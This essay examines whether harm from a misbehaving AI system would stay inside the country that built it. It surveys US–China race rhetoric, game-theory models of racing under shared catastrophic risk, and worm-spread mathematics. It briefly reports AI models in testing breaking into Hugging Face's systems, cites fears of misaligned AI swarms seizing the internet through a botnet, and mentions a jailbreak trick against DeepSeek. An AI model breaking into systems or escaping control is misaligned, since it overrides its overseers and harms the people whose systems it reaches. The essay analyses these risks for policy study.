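# Would the harm from a misbehaving AI system stay inside the country that built it?

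## The assumption, and where it enters arguments for an AI race

The locality assumption is that harm from a misbehaving AI system falls only or mainly on the country that built it. A system misbehaves when it causes harm its developer did not intend, because it has a fault, misreads its task or pursues aims of its own. Misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause harm, is a separate problem, although policy documents often treat the two together.

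This assumption matters to how fast a country should build powerful AI. Officials and company leaders, especially in the United States, have argued for speed by saying that China would otherwise get there first. If a failed system hurts only the country that made it, each country can decide for itself how much danger to accept. But if the harm crosses borders, a country that hurries risks other people's lives and money as well as its own, and is also exposed to the systems its rivals build in a hurry.

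### The race argument

A race argument is an argument that a country should build powerful AI quickly because a rival would otherwise build it first. The usual premises are that whoever has the most capable AI will gain a large and perhaps lasting economic and military advantage, and that the rival is close behind and will not stop. The conclusion is that slowing down would give the rival that advantage.

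The Trump administration made this official policy in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes the country as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). On 13 September, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help with the technology's risks, according to the same outlet's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the belief behind such remarks to many American policymakers and think tanks. They believe that the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that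 matches people across most valuable tasks, wins outright.

AI companies make the argument too. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a halt to development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had made the argument much more fully in May, in *2028* (2026). *2028* starts from the claim that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for everyone. It says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking, that better systems would free the party from depending on human enforcers, and that new military capabilities could reach the field in weeks. Anthropic therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, chiefly by restricting China's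 access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models. It also argues that a lead would help safety, because in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models with fewer checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

Most of this concerns what a working system does for its owner. But in *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

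### Two places where locality can enter

One version of the assumption is that a country's safety risk is its own to take. Racing raises the chance of an accident. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the systems become more powerful. A country may accept this danger in exchange for a better chance of winning. If all the resulting harm would fall at home, its own voters and regulators are the right people to judge that choice.

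In May 2026 Trump dropped a planned order on powerful AI models. He then signed another, under which developers voluntarily share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. In September the White House reached an accord with the AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Both accounts describe arrangements between the American government and American companies.

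The other version of the assumption is that an AI accident in a rival country would harm only that country. Bessent warns about a China whose AI works, but not about one whose AI fails. That omission is reasonable if the harm from a failure would stay inside China. An American government could then push China to hurry without endangering Americans. If the harm would spread, the same pressure would put Americans at risk.

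If a government cares only about its own citizens, the possibility that its AI accidents could harm other countries gives it no reason to stop racing. But a rival's accident could harm its own citizens, so it has to take that risk into account. Arguments from national interest therefore depend more on the assumption that a rival's accident would harm only the rival, even though that assumption is harder to spot.

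### Whether anyone states it

None of the statements quoted above contains the locality assumption. Readers can only infer it from what the statements leave out, and the omission can have other causes. In Ireland Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", which is a claim about how likely an accident is, not about where the damage would fall. A government may also expect the damage to spread to other countries but not count it. So we can fairly say that some race arguments need the locality assumption, or something with the same effect, but we have less reason to say that the people who make them believe it.

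When supporters of an American lead discuss accidents, they tend to deny that the harm would stay in the country that built the system. Anthropic wrote in the same May paper that the world has an interest in safe AI "regardless of where it is developed and deployed". In an earlier statement on the Paris AI summit, it listed the autonomous risks of powerful systems among "global security dangers". In the May paper, Anthropic also treats the safety practices of Chinese companies as everybody's concern. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. However, that comparison measures misuse. It supports the view that the effects of a rival's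 carelessness cross borders when someone wants to cause harm, but it provides little evidence about a system that goes wrong by itself.

Amodei (2026) addressed that case directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months before the second essay, and called for slowing progress and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI systems could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That damage would cross borders, yet Amodei still holds that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

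The two positions are compatible. Someone who thinks that an accident anywhere would hurt everyone, and that the rival country is less careful, has a reason to want the more careful country to lead. But this argument for racing is different from Bessent's, and it depends on the leading country actually being more careful and remaining so during the race.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). I think this small step is only weak evidence against locality, because such a channel can also keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is useful wherever the damage falls.

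### The view that an accident anywhere endangers everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute most completely reject the idea that the harm would stay in one country. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers using present methods grow an AI system through training and cannot choose its aims with any precision. They argue that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task, would then pursue aims incompatible with human survival, and people would be unable to stop it. This argument applies whichever country builds the system, so on their account no country would win a race to build one.

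The conclusion follows only for a system able to overpower all of humanity. Analysts interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) accepted that an extinction event would devastate both China and the United States, but disagreed about how likely one is. For a system that can only wreck a company's records or jam a payment network, the book's argument doesn't show whether the harm would stay in the country that built it.

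The economist Kenneth Rogoff reached a milder version of the same view in 2026, after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rogoff wrote in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* that winning the race will matter little if it creates "hazards that no country can contain". Rogoff compared the breach with the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. In doing so, Rogoff assumes the point in dispute, which is whether harm from AI would cross borders. A virus can reproduce in human bodies anywhere, whereas an AI system needs suitable computers and access to them. Rogoff also acknowledged that the models had caused no serious harm.

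A more modest argument against locality is based on how AI products spread, and assumes neither superintelligence nor an epidemic. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe the dangers of advanced AI as global externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Because people use AI products across borders, and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders too, Ho and colleagues suggest that national regulation may fail to protect a state even inside its own territory. They do not estimate how much of the harm would fall abroad.

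### Where a system is built, where it runs and where it is used

The phrase "the country that built it" conflates where an AI system is trained, where it runs, and where it is used, which can be three different countries. Suppose a US company trains a model, a data centre in Finland runs it, and a bank in Brazil uses it to approve payments. If the model starts refusing valid payments, the first losses are in Brazil, and if it interferes with the machines it runs on, the trouble starts in Finland. The US company may lose customers and face lawsuits, but those losses are of a different kind and may be much smaller.

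Locality is most plausible when the three places coincide, as when a developer is still testing a system on closed machines in its own country. It is least plausible for an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies and may not know where they are.

Advocates of racing want their country's AI systems to be used abroad. In its 2025 action plan, the administration set out to spread American AI systems "throughout the world" and to encourage open-weight models. Anthropic counts global distribution, meaning whose AI the world economy runs on, as one of four fronts in the contest with China. A country that won on these terms would have its systems in use almost everywhere, and their faults would appear abroad as soon as they appeared at home. The locality assumption therefore becomes weaker for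 a country's own systems the more completely that country wins.

### Reach and harm

The reach of a program or system is the set of countries in which it interacts with machines or people, whether or not it harms them. An AI system that logged in to servers in 30 countries, read a few files and left would have a wide reach but do little harm. A program that shuts down the computers of one port has a reach of one country, but importers in several others lose money. The locations of the affected machines are therefore a poor guide to which countries are harmed.

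The spillover ratio, *s*, is the loss another country suffers divided by the loss suffered by the country that built the system. If the country that built it loses $10 billion and a neighbour loses $2 billion, *s* for that neighbour is 0.2. A ratio of 0 means the other country loses nothing, and 1 means the two countries lose the same amount. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when a system is used mostly abroad.

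Most of the harm can fall outside the building country even when *s* is small for each rival. If 50 countries each have an *s* of 0.1, each loses a tenth of what the building country loses, but together they lose five times as much.

### Older malware as evidence

Much of the evidence on how harmful software crosses borders comes from malware, software that people write to do harm. An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to gain access to a machine. The payload is the part of a harmful program that does the damage, for instance by scrambling files, while other parts spread the program. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without anyone running it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or updates they already trust, so they install the harmful code themselves. Some malware has a kill switch, a built-in condition that stops it when met.

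An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps, with little or no human direction. A misbehaving agent would encounter the same networks, unrepaired flaws and trusted updates as a worm does, so malware is a useful comparison. Amodei's botnet, for example, would be a familiar kind of malware created by an AI. Decades of malware cases, some with counts of infected machines or estimates of losses, show how far unwanted code can spread.

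The comparison is limited mainly because people released most malware on purpose, while the question here is about systems that go wrong. It can overstate or understate how far harm from an AI system would spread. An attacker who wants to hurt a foreign country chooses targets there, so a large share of losses abroad may reflect the attacker's aim more than how easily harm crosses borders. But a careful attacker may also include a kill switch or a check for one particular target, and nobody builds such limits into a failure they did not foresee. Malware is therefore better evidence about the routes harm can take than about how often an AI system will fail or what it will do when it fails. Faulty updates that a vendor sends out by mistake are closer to the accidents at issue, but a faulty update does not spread itself to new machines.

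A typical worm repeats a fixed method and stops spreading once enough people repair the flaw it uses, whereas an AI agent can try another method. But a worm is small enough to run on almost any computer it reaches, while a large AI model needs expensive hardware to run.

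## How the share of harm that falls abroad changes the case for racing

A government that cares only about its own citizens can have more reason to race when more of the harm from a misbehaving AI system would spread abroad. If an accident in the rival country would hurt its citizens as much as one at home, staying out of the race does not protect them. The strength of this effect depends mostly on whether one country or both end up building a system, and on whether the rival becomes more careful once nobody is competing with it.

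### A game with two countries

A small game makes the reasoning exact. It is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are not estimates of anything.

Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Each counts only its own gains and losses. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning, and only the winner builds a system. A country that races alone is certain to win. If both hold back, nobody builds a system and each gets a payoff of 0.

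The winner of the race gains *V*, and the loser loses *K* from living with a rival that has the more powerful AI. The winner's system misbehaves with probability *p*. If it does, the country that built it suffers harm *L* and the other country suffers harm *sL*, where *s* is the spillover ratio. The winner keeps *V* even if its system misbehaves.

Now suppose that the rival races. A country that holds back loses the contest and remains exposed to the rival's system, so it can expect −*K* − *psL*. A country that races gets the same result in the half of cases where it loses, and *V* − *pL* in the half where it wins. Racing therefore beats holding back by half the difference between these two results:

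½ × [(*V* − *pL*) − (−*K* − *psL*)] = (*V* + *K*)/2 − *pL*(1 − *s*)/2

Here (*V* + *K*)/2 is the value of contesting the prize, and *pL*(1 − *s*)/2 is the extra harm a country takes on by competing to build the system.

If *V* is 10, *K* is 6 and *pL* is 20 (for example, a 20% chance of losing 100), the gain from racing against a racing rival is 8 − 10(1 − *s*), or 10*s* − 2. This is negative when *s* is below 0.2 and positive above that. The table shows what one country can expect in each case.

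| Spillover ratio *s* | Both race | Holds back while the rival races | Races while the rival holds back | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −13 | −16 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −18 | −26 | −10 | 0 |

When all the harm stays at home, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither country races. When the share of harm that falls abroad is above 0.2, each country does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, a country loses 10 by racing and nothing by holding back, but if the rival races, it loses less by racing too. With fully shared harm, two countries that race lose 18 each, and a country that stopped alone would lose 26.

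### Why sharing the harm weakens the reason to hold back

When *s* is 1, a country that stays out of the race gives up its chance of the prize and avoids none of the harm, because the rival's system would do it as much damage as its own would. When *s* is 0, staying out keeps it safe from any accident. If *s* is above 1, accidents hurt the other country more than the builder, and a country would even prefer to have the dangerous system at home.

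However, the spillover ratio changes the choice only when the expected harm is large. In general, racing is the best reply to a racing rival once *s* exceeds 1 − (*V* + *K*)/*pL*. In the example, this threshold is below zero if *pL* is below 16, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival even when all the harm is local. If *pL* is 8, racing is best whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses the standard name for this situation, a prisoner's dilemma.

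With *pL* at 20, an agreement is easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country gains by breaking it once each believes the other will hold back. The agreement also becomes more valuable as more of the harm falls abroad. At *s* = 0 the countries would have held back without an agreement, while at *s* = 1 it prevents a loss of 18 for each country.

But with more spillover, a country also needs more trust in its rival before it holds back. At *s* = 0.5, holding back is the better choice if the country thinks there is at least a 23% chance that its rival will do the same. At *s* = 1, that threshold rises to 44%. Evidence that AI accidents would cross borders therefore strengthens the case for an agreement, but not for stopping alone.

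### If both countries build a system

The result changes if a country that loses the race can still finish its system. Suppose that every country that races builds one, and that the harms add up. The winner still gains *V* and the loser still loses *K*. If both race, each can expect (*V* − *K*)/2 − *pL* − *psL*. A country that holds back while the rival races can again expect −*K* − *psL*. The harm from the rival's system, *psL*, is the same in both cases, so a country gains (*V* + *K*)/2 − *pL* by racing, whatever *s* is.

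With the earlier numbers this is −12, so neither country races even if all the harm is shared. If *pL* were 5 instead, a country would gain 3 by racing, so both would race. The spillover ratio would then affect only how much each lost, from 3 if the harm is local to 8 if it is fully shared. In deciding whether to race, each country would consider only the harm its own system did at home.

Which version is more realistic depends on what one expects from the technology. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will decide everything expects only one system to matter. The version with two systems better fits the faults of ordinary AI products, since a failure at an American company does not prevent one at a Chinese company.

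*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of competing companies in which the dangers also add up. Each company develops its own system, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. Each company considers the damage to itself but not to the others. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the companies jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

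Gan removes the causes of racing one at a time. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%, even though each lab still ignores the harm to its rivals. If the labs still compete for the prize but count all the danger their own research adds, the chance falls only to 33%. In this scenario, the prize drives the race more than the neglect of other people's losses does. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to what it could win by speed. Part of this result comes from Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed the scenario assumed.

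### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Shared harm can also have no effect on when a country deploys a system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries that are developing AGI and can each deploy at any time. Waiting leaves more time for safety research. The country that deploys first pays an investment cost *I* and, if its system is aligned (does what people intend), takes nearly the whole prize. If it is not aligned, both countries suffer the same loss *D*.

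Each country compares leading with following. The follower gets no prize but still suffers the harm *D* if the leader's system fails. Because a country faces *D* with the same probability whether it leads or follows, *D* cancels out of the comparison. A country therefore deploys once the prize is worth *I*/π, where π is the chance that the system is aligned, and the size of the disaster does not affect this threshold.

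However, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose the investment is 1, the chance of alignment is one half, and the harm to each country from a disaster is 20. The countries deploy when the prize reaches 2, although deployment has a negative expected value for the leader until the prize reaches 22. If the harm is 40, they still deploy at 2, but the suicide region extends to 42.

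This is the two-country game at *s* = 1, with deployment dates in place of a single choice. Tan contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where a country can avoid the war by not striking first. In that standoff, a larger disaster does deter countries from striking, because waiting protects them from it.

Tan proposes making the builder bear more of the loss. A country or company would deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification. The follower would not share that cost, so the cost would not cancel out. In the two-country game, such a penalty lowers *s*. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make the leader wait as long as someone who counted both countries' losses, and Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat, but it would also require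 an authority that could collect from a sovereign state. Such an authority is hard to imagine without an agreement between the rivals.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed half, neither country would gain by going first, and the suicide region would disappear.

### Harm that falls on the careless player

Some race models confine the danger to the developer who takes the risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Skipping safety work saves money and makes a developer faster, but it risks a setback that wipes out that developer's earnings. In the main version, a careful opponent loses nothing from the setback, which corresponds to a spillover ratio of 0.

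Even so, the developers do not always choose safety. Suppose the race is short, the final prize is large, and skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Safe development would then be better for everyone once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but unsafe development keeps spreading until that chance reaches about 78%. Local harm was enough to stop both countries in the two-country game because the expected loss was twice the prize, whereas a careless developer in this model can lose only what it has earned.

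In a supplement, Han and colleagues let part of the harm reach the careful developer, who then loses a fraction of its own earnings when the careless one has a setback. This fraction works much like *s*. Changing it makes almost no difference in short races, because a careful developer who faces a faster opponent has already lost the big prize and has little other income to lose.

In long races, where regular earnings matter more than the final prize, sharing the harm makes careless development more common. The supplement's formula gives the thresholds for a case with no monitoring, where safety work costs half of what a developer would otherwise earn. Developers who stay safe as long as their opponents do will displace careless ones once the chance of a setback exceeds 25% if the harm falls only on the careless developer, or 50% if it is fully shared. The threshold rises because, as in the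 two-country game, being careful no longer protects the careful player.

Han and colleagues consider this an improvement, because in their long races some risk-taking makes everybody better off. That judgement depends on setbacks costing only earnings, so it would not apply to a disaster that also harmed people outside the race.

### If holding back makes a disaster less likely

The two-country game treats the winner's system as equally dangerous whether or not anyone was chasing the winner. This is doubtful if competition makes developers careless. Suppose instead that a system misbehaves with probability *p* after a contested race, but with a lower probability *q* if its builder had no competitor. The gain from racing against a racing rival becomes:

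(*V* + *K*)/2 − *pL*(1 + *s*)/2 + *qsL*

If *q* is less than half of *p*, more spillover now makes racing less attractive. With fully shared harm and the earlier numbers, holding back is the better reply whenever *qL* is below 12, compared with 20 for a contested race. A country that holds back gives up the prize but gets a safer rival. But a low *qL* can also undermine mutual restraint, because a country whose rival holds back would gain by building alone if *qL* is below 10.

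Several published models link restraint to safety in this way, but they differ in what a player can do to reduce the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The winner's safety level sets the chance of disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it, so the harm is fully shared. A quantity called enmity measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

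By cutting its precautions slightly, a team improves its chance of winning. The extra danger matters only if it would have won anyway, because otherwise another team's precautions determine the risk. When nobody knows how capable any team is, and capability and caution matter about equally, two teams at full enmity take half of the possible precautions, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. But if two teams have an enmity of one half, they take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. So when harm is fully shared, whether the race leads to disaster depends on how much each side minds losing, which *K* measures in the two-country game.

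If the two teams at full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader whose rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

The assumption that losing is never worse than disaster also means that, at full enmity, disaster is no worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit, so the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed anything a state could win. In its model, two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk that the winner's system escapes control, and pausing to make their own system safe. Both suffer the harm from a disaster, which the model measures on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

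Their formulas give specific thresholds when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the better-prepared state is fairly sure to win. If the harm from a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each prefers to pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each prefers to do what the other does, as in the two-country game with *s* above 0.2.

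In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a large enough shared disaster deters racing, while in Tan's model the size of the disaster is irrelevant. Everybody bears the harm in both models, and the results differ because of what a state achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, a follower that holds back leaves the leader's risk unchanged. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has about an 18% chance of finishing first, with a safe system, so pausing lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. That small reduction is worth a great deal if the disaster is bad enough.

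The word "pause" is misleading, however, because pausing in the model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium under which nobody builds. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them builds a superintelligence safely. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, it could not replace its rival's risky system with a safe one, and a state in the model would have no reason to pause alone.

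Slowing down can also reduce the danger by giving safety knowledge time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. In the model, a disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. The leader can therefore reduce the danger to itself by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up.

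Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, permanent racing is unstable because the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never stops. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. In one example at this level, a leader whose rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit if it slows down temporarily, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps going. The difference is so small that the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

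### Whether rivals could agree to hold back

An agreement is worth most when the harm is shared, but the reasons for expecting one to hold differ between models. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a system able to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its own country, and to all of humanity, if people lost control of it. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but will race if it expects the other to.

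In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. In the two-country game, these outcomes rank in the same order whenever *s* is above 0.2. This ranking holds even with no direct military conflict, as long as the expected harm is large enough.

Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers of a race. A rival might attack data centres before the system is finished, and even a system that stays under control could give the few people who run it enough power to end democracy at home. The loss of democracy would fall mainly on the builder's own citizens. This gives a country a private reason to hold back that does not cancel as shared harm does, though it might not deter the leaders who would gain the power.

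To address the problem of trust, they propose verification, meaning ways for each state to check that the other is not building a superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh support this indirectly. They find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide new capabilities, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Tan is less hopeful. Tan thinks checks would calm both sides while neither was close to AGI, but a country that could see its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

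*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds, according to Tan's summary, that stable cooperation is possible when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. The matching condition in the two-country game is that *pL* exceeds *V*, so a country would not want to race alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

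Tan does not dispute this for countries that have yet to decide whether to race. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each country assumes that its rival will deploy if it does not. The model has no option in which nobody builds, so the size of a shared disaster cannot affect a country's decision. Whether Tan's pessimism is justified therefore depends on whether governments can still restore that option, which is a political question outside the model.

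### If one country is more careful

So far both countries' systems have been equally dangerous. To test the argument that the more careful country should lead, let a country's own system misbehave with probability *p*₁ and its rival's with probability *p*₂. Racing against a racing rival then gains:

(*V* + *K*)/2 − *L*(*p*₁ − *sp*₂)/2

If *s*, the share of harm that falls abroad, is 0, the rival's carelessness has no effect on the choice, so the argument holds only if the locality assumption is false. When harm is fully shared, the careful country gains 13 by racing if the expected loss is 20 from its own system and 30 from the rival's, compared with 8 if both systems were equally dangerous.

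Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. If each country believes it is the careful one, both race harder, even though at least one of them is wrong. Even a country that is right would prefer an agreement. In the example above, the careful country loses 23 if both race and nothing if both hold back.

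## Programs that copy themselves across the internet

A worm can infect only machines that have the flaw it exploits, but it can usually reach those machines in any country, so its author's nationality has little effect on where it spreads. Researchers have counted infected machines by country in several large outbreaks. These counts give a rough idea of the spillover ratio, although they measure infections rather than losses.

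### How a worm finds its next machine

Machines on the internet contact each other by numerical address. IPv4, the addressing system the early worms relied on, has about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible addresses.

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, spread by generating a random number, treating it as an address and trying to connect to a web server there. At most addresses nothing answered, and it tried another. If a server did answer, the worm sent a request too long for the memory that the software had set aside for it. On vulnerable servers, the excess overwrote neighbouring memory and the machine began to run the worm's code. The new copy then began its own search while the old one continued. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver explain in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that each infected machine ran 99 of these searches at once.

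At no point does the worm need to know which country an address belongs to.

In 1982 two researchers at Xerox, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, wrote early worms for harmless jobs such as posting announcements. According to *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, researchers gave up the idea after concluding that a malfunction could have dire consequences.

### How fast a worm grows

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver describe the growth of a randomly searching worm with one equation. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected at time *t*. Let *K* be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all of them are still free of the worm. Then:

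d*i*/d*t* = *Ki*(1 − *i*)

The left side is the rate at which the infected share grows. If every vulnerable machine that a copy found were new, the share would grow at the rate *Ki*. But a share *i* of those machines already have the worm, and infecting them again adds nothing, so only the fraction 1 − *i* counts. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

*i* = *e*^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + *e*^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

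Here *e* is the constant, about 2.718, and *T* is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Infections grow exponentially at first, then level off long after *T* because few targets remain.

*K* depends on how fast each copy searches and how many targets exist. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) gives it as *rN*/2³², where *r* is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour and *N* is the number of vulnerable machines in the world. If each infected machine tries 6 addresses a second and 360,000 machines are vulnerable, *K* is about 1.8 per hour. Staniford and colleagues got the same figure for Code Red by fitting the equation to the traffic that reached one site, and the *Code-Red* study got 1.6 from other data.

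While *i* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/*K* hours, or about every 23 minutes if *K* is 1.8. Later papers often give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. That figure matches 1/*K*, the average time an infected machine needs to find one more, if *K* is 1.6. In the equation, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, not 2.

The model fitted Code Red's first day reasonably well, although it ignores repairs, differences between machines and the firewalls that shield private networks. When the worm became active again on 1 August, *K* had fallen to about 0.7, which suggests that the number of vulnerable machines had dropped below 40% of its earlier level.

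### Why random searching ignores borders

The growth equation has no term for countries. If a worm picks addresses at random and its country of origin holds a share *h* of the world's vulnerable machines, each new infection falls in that country with probability *h*, wherever the infecting machine is. The chance that the first *n* infections are all domestic is therefore *h*ⁿ.

With *h* at 0.4, this chance is 40% after one infection, 16% after two, about 6% after three and about 1 in 10,000 after ten. At Code Red's speed, one infected machine leads to an average of three more in about an hour. At the speed of Slammer, a 2003 worm, this takes about 16 seconds.

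A worm takes longer to spread abroad when its home country has a larger share of the vulnerable machines, but a larger share does not prevent the spread. Even if that country had 90% of them, the chance that the worm had not yet spread abroad would fall below 10% by the 22nd infection. If it had 1%, the first infection would almost certainly be abroad.

The calculation fails if the worm targets nearby addresses more often than distant ones. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, chose half of its targets from the same block of 16.8 million addresses as the infected machine, three eighths from the same block of 65,536, and the remaining eighth from the whole internet. If all the nearby addresses are in the same country and vulnerable machines are equally common everywhere, then with *h* at 0.4 each infection has a 7.5% chance of landing abroad, and the chance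 that the first three are all domestic rises from 6% to 79%.

However, it falls to about 10% after 30 infections, which would take a little over two hours at Code Red's speed. Real networks would change these numbers in both directions. Vulnerable machines often cluster, which would keep more infections inside the country, but a large block of addresses can include more than one country, which would send more infections abroad.

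### How a network telescope counts infections

The country figures for these worms come mostly from network telescopes, which are blocks of internet addresses that no machine uses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic they receive comes mainly from faulty settings, attacks and programs that try addresses blindly. The telescopes record each sender's address and do not reply.

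The University of California's network telescope in San Diego covered one IPv4 address in 256, so it received about one in every 256 random probes from a worm, as CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* explains. If a telescope covers a share *p* of all addresses and an infected machine tries *r* addresses a second, its first probe arrives after 1/(*rp*) seconds on average. For a machine that tries ten addresses a second, the average wait is 26 seconds with the San Diego telescope, 1.8 hours with a telescope of 65,536 addresses, and more than 13 years with a single address. Researchers divide the number of probes received by *p* to estimate how many the worm sent in total. They count infections by country by looking up the location of each sender's address.

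These counts can be wrong because network telescopes record addresses rather than machines. Many internet providers give a customer a new address from time to time, so one infected machine can be counted more than once. Over two weeks in August 2001, Code Red's probes came from about two million addresses, but no more than about 143,000 of them were active in any ten-minute period. Counting over a short period reduces this error. Telescopes can also undercount, because infected machines in an office that share one public address appear as a single machine.

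A telescope also misrepresents the spread of a worm that probes some addresses more often than others, and it can miss infected machines that send few probes. A machine that tries only ten random addresses has less than a 4% chance of reaching even a telescope as large as San Diego's. During a big outbreak, the traffic can overload the network around the telescope, which then misses probes when they are most numerous. Worms that spread by email do not probe random addresses at all. Telescopes also do not measure the harm an infection does to its victim.

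Researchers would see less of a similar outbreak today. Degen, Kempen and colleagues report in *Through a Smaller Lens* that over ten years the San Diego telescope has shrunk by 34% and another large American telescope, run by Merit Network, by 96%. IPv4 addresses have become scarce, and their owners want to use them.

### Code Red

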